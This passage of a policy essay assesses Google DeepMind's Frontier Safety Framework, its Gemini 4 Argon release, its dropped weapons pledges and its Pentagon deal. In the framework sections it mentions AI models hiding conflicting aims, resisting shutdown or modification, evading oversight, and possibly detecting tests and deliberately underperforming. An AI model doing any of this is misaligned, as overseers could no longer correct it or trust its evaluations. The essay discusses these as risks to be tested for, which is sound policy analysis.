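The first version was more explicit about pausing. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. Allowing other protocols left a large loophole, but a hold was one of the two named responses. In version 2.0, a response plan might involve a hold. The passages on response plans in version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier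 Safety Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 don't mention one. The current rules have the kind of thresholds that Legg called sensible in 2023, but not the explicit pause that was meant to go with them.

Google has also dropped its timetable for testing. Under version 1.0, it aimed to run evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 calls for a full assessment before a model's first external release, and another for a later version if its new abilities might undermine the reasoning in the earlier assessment. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test much earlier. But a lab can do a lot of research with an unreleased model, which is why Amadori objected to rules that restrict only deployment.

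Other changes have made the Framework stronger. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D, and left misaligned AI for later. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, February 2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. In September 2025, version 3.0 added harmful manipulation and the risk that a model might resist being shut down or modified (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.0's misalignment thresholds were only illustrative, and no decision depended on them.

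Version 3.1 replaced them with the stealth TCL, which does affect decisions. Version 3.0 said Google would accept the risk from a model at a CCL "if, for example," the mitigations were good enough. Version 3.1 also removed "for example", which makes the conditions look much more like requirements.

The new treatment of misalignment still leaves a gap. A model that was very good at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research would reach only a TCL. It would need no safety case and have no recommended security level, even though Google couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

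### How rivals' models affect the decision

Several clauses connect Google's decisions to what other developers do. For the misuse domains, the residual risk assessment can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival has already released a model at the same threshold with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds less risk.

This is correct as a calculation about a single release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack is 1% and Google's model would raise it to 4%, adding three percentage points. If a rival releases a similar model first, the chance is already 4%. Most criminals who want help already have it, so Google's release might only raise the chance to 4.5%. Google's model and safeguards are the same in both cases, but the risk added by its release falls from three points to half a point.

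If every lab reasons this way, the total risk can climb without any lab believing that it is adding much. One careless release by a rival makes a second by Google look nearly harmless, and the rival can then cite Google's model when it releases its next one.

The security clause works in a similar way and applies to every domain. Google may judge a model's security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. The clause doesn't specify whether that means the best-protected of those models or the worst. If every lab with a model that could automate AI research had only level 2 security, Google could use the clause to justify level 2 as well, despite recommending level 4. The clause matters most when several labs are close in capability, as they are now, because a developer far ahead of the others would have no similar model to use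 as a comparison.

Google argues that some protections benefit society only if the whole field adopts them. The argument is strongest for security against theft, because expensive protection at Google achieves little if a hostile government can steal an equally capable model from another company. Google therefore presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, and says that the field as a whole must adopt level 4.

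But a protection that works best when every company adopts it can still do some good when only one does. A thief may not know which lab is easiest to steal from, and each well-protected model is one fewer to steal. Google could also put pressure on other companies by promising to meet its recommended levels for a fixed period and withdraw if they didn't follow. As written, the clauses let the least careful competitor lower the standard for everybody, which makes part of the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis complains about a feature of his own company's safety rules.

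### Who decides

The Framework's governance section is a single paragraph. Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns, but gives no names or job titles. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that readers can't tell who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

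The GovAI assessment is favourable overall. It welcomes the TCLs because they trigger action before a risk becomes severe, and level 2+ because insider threats are a growing concern. But it calls the definition of the stealth TCL vague and says it is unclear what tests would show that a model had reached it. This matters because the stealth TCL is arguably the most important new threshold. The assessment also notes that Google doesn't say when it would consult outsiders or what it would show them, whereas Anthropic has committed to external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

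That last criticism seems to me the most serious, because so many of the Framework's conditions depend on Google's assessment of its own work. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google only "aims" to share relevant information with governments. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would give outsiders a larger role.

At the end of August 2026, Сизов reported that Google would move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, from DeepMind to its public policy and government relations division in September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the move would compromise their independence and access. A team outside the laboratory could also be freer to criticise it, but only if it still has early access to the models and the power to delay them.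 The published rules don't settle whether it would have either.

### The Framework in use

Google DeepMind reported its first alerts in 2025, for two models that Google released. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the cyber critical capability level (CCL), though not the CCL itself. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for the CCL covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

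*Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven companies' models, rated the chemical and biological reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It rated the reporting for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus higher and found none for DeepSeek's R1. More detail wouldn't remove the uncertainty in the risk estimates. Google DeepMind said in its November report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios were highly uncertain because there is so little history to go on.

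By October 2026 the reporting was much more extensive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing in all three misuse domains, which is more outside involvement than Google firmly commits to in the Framework. In the CBRN section, Google also considers whether Argon can tell it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. A model that did this could stay below an alert threshold despite having the ability the threshold was meant to detect.

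Google found that Argon was causing "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. That suggests it hadn't reached the acceleration CCL, which requires a substantial speed-up to have already happened. Google also found that parts of the research were becoming automated, with people still involved. This is roughly what one would expect on the way to the CCL, and Google can use its own records of its research speed to judge how far away the CCL is.

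On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Argon from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, who got access without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide, so there was a good case for letting defenders have it first.

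This staged release fits the Framework, which can allow a small private deployment when a public one wouldn't be acceptable. It also shows that Google will sometimes keep a finished model from the public on safety grounds. The restriction lasted 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that the model was available to everyone.

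## Has Google kept its published commitments?

Google has mostly kept its promises to publish safety information, though it was once several weeks late. Its record on military promises is worse. In February 2025 it withdrew its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work, which appears to break an assurance it gave when it bought DeepMind.

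### How the weapons pledge came and went

Google wrote its AI Principles after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract. At least 13 resigned, by TechSpot's count, though *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number in the dozens.

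Google chose not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published the Principles. They consisted of seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list of four applications Google would not pursue. Google called the objectives "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It planned to keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

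On 4 February 2025, in a post titled *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and Manyika announced a new version of Google's *AI Principles* without the list. The table compares the four pledges with the nearest wording in the new version.

| What Google said in 2018 it would not design or deploy | Nearest wording since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
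| Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help someone do so | None |
| Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms | None, apart from a general promise to promote privacy |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Google will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" those principles |

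Google had already promised in 2018 to go ahead only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Its separate ban on weapons applied however large the benefits were. The rewrite removed that ban but kept the test of benefits against risks.

The old weapons pledge was narrow enough that Google could have argued it didn't cover a general-purpose model like Gemini, because injuring people was never the model's principal purpose. But Google had also written, without that qualification, that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons".

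One reason Hassabis and Manyika gave for the change was that countries were competing for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They also pointed out that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies now had their own standards. None of this explains why Google had to drop the surveillance pledge, since a democracy can defend itself without violating internationally accepted norms on surveillance.

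In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was well placed to, such as in defending against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but said some countries were building them. He argued that capable models were now widely available and largely "commoditized".

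That last argument, that Google adds little harm by supplying technology everyone can get elsewhere, resembles the Framework's clause on rivals' models. But the Pentagon later pressed hard for the leading American models and punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, which it would probably not have done if any model had met its needs.

Human rights groups objected to the new wording and to how easily Google had made the change. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The reference was still there when ConductAtlas captured a copy in September 2026. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) warned that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance and for generating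 targets.

The privacy group EPIC described the change as a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It is more accurate to say that Google withdrew the promise, since it announced the change and had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. Either way, people who relied on the pledge lost it. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch noted that Google's workers had been able to cite the old Principles when they objected to a project. It concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law.

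The same post announced version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind also dates to 4 February 2025. Google therefore strengthened its rules on model theft and deceptive AI on the day it dropped its limits on military use. The Framework's rules depend on how capable a model is, so they can't replace the old list, which covered what Google would let people do with its AI.

### The Pentagon deal

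DeepMind's founders had obtained a stricter promise than anything in the Principles. According to Hassabis, the terms of the 2014 sale ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, quotes Hassabis's statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis, Legg and Dean signed it as individuals.

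Google later took on a $200 million Pentagon contract and, in late April 2026, amended it to give the military access to Gemini for classified work, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The military can use the models for any lawful governmental purpose. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

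The agreement's limits are weak. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes a clause saying the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control. Another clause denies Google a right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He also thought Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that interfered with a lawful use.

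The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to, because American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that legal experts say this amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, but the comparison is provisional because OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

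The 2014 assurance is the promise that looks broken. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and the Pentagon may now use it for secret military work. Google could argue that the 2023 merger changed what counts as DeepMind's technology, or that the founders had agreed to drop the condition, but it doesn't seem to have done so publicly.

It is harder to judge whether the signatories have broken the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. There is no public evidence that Gemini controls a weapon, though Google wouldn't necessarily know if it did.

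Google's remaining principle is to weigh benefits against harms, but it can't weigh uses that the military keeps secret. This is the most serious problem with the deal, and Turner argues the point in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

Refusing would have hurt Google. When Anthropic turned down similar terms, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted. Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. In practice, Google distinguishes between building a particular weapon and selling a general model that the buyer might use in one, as it did in 2018 and 2025.

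A spokesperson quoted in *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations* said Google remained committed to the consensus against using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If Google is committed to this, it could have asked for the contract to prohibit such uses with the words "shall not".

### Hassabis's answer and the staff's

Hassabis has defended military work mainly by citing its least controversial uses. According to TechSpot, he told a staff meeting in January 2026 that he was comfortable with Google's position and that it made sense to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. Few of his critics object to such help, and Google could have provided it under a much narrower contract.

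Turner also quotes him as saying, after the 2025 rewrite, that "nothing's changed about our principles". The claim is true of the test that weighs benefits against risks, but false of the list.

Turner tried to get Google to offer better terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have allowed uses such as missile defence while ruling out targeting without human control. It would also have set up an internal review body and required Google to tell its AI staff each year if it had overruled that body. Turner messaged Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. By Turner's account, they passed him on to junior colleagues and gave no assessment before Google signed. Turner left on 9 June.

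Turner's account is one-sided, but it bears on Hassabis's best reason for staying in the race, which is influence. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety guarantees that didn't rely on trust, and had later put his energy into building trust and having a seat "at the table". Turner replies that this influence didn't produce a single binding limit in the Pentagon contract. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Nobody outside the company can tell whether he did, which is a good reason to want guarantees in writing.

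More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the deal. Staff then learned from news stories that Google had signed the deal. A researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, far fewer than the Maven petition. In May, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In June, a Google director resigned over the contracts (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

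Resignations continued in October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she began to question her role after learning of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google supplies Israel with AI tools. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees who protested against that contract.

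This time Google didn't back down. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, says that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Workers must also have had less leverage because Google's rivals were willing to sign, so the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

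The dispute may still have harmed Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) mentions a groundswell of pushback from staff, and company sources blamed low morale for part of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### Late safety reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. Google hasn't withdrawn that last promise, but its current Framework has no equally clear rule against further development.

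The companies also promised to be open about how they put the commitments into practice, except where the information was commercially sensitive or would increase risk. They agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing the risks. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. Its model card, a short document describing a model and its testing, appeared 22 days later, on 16 April. The card had little detail on dangerous capabilities, and a fuller account came later. Google said it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available, which for 2.5 Pro was in June, so by that definition the card was early. But the danger from a model depends on who can use it, and within a week of the launch Google was offering 2.5 Pro to the public for free.

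Campaigners from PauseAI held a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office at the end of June. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them and that its testers included Britain's AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

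This commitment is better described as kept late than as broken, because Google did publish the information and had never agreed to a date. But nobody outside the company could use the report to object before the model's public release.

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Google released a report with the model that compared it against the Framework's thresholds and explained why Google judged it safe to deploy. This time the AI Security Institute had early access, and Google named three of its independent evaluators: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The Framework does not name the body that approves model releases, but Google identified it as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum.

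*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach on the day the model was released to the public, though vetted cyber defenders already had access. Google's longer safety report covers outside testing in far more depth than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card did.

Independent graders have put Google DeepMind slightly behind its closest rivals. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind got a C, up from a C- that July, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. The institute campaigns for slower AI development and may be harsh, but all three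 companies were graded by the same standards. The grade predates both the Pentagon deal and version 3.1 of the Framework.

### Rules that Google can't rewrite

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A reporting delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro could now be illegal.

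But Google writes its own framework, so the law mostly holds it to what it has chosen to promise. If the Framework lets Google "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, Google can comply by making that assessment. The law may encourage vaguer promises, because they are harder to break.

European rules give regulators more information and stronger powers. Google has signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The code requires it to write a safety framework and send regulators a report on each of its most capable models by the time of release. The public may see only a summary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Alphabet's annual revenue is roughly $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or about 12,000 times California's maximum for a single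 violation.

Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Google and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check Google's assessments of its own models, but only if the auditor can examine unreleased models and publish its findings.

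Google did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that November, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Signing would have committed Google to little, so its absence is odd given that the chairman of its AI laboratory says AI rules have to be international.
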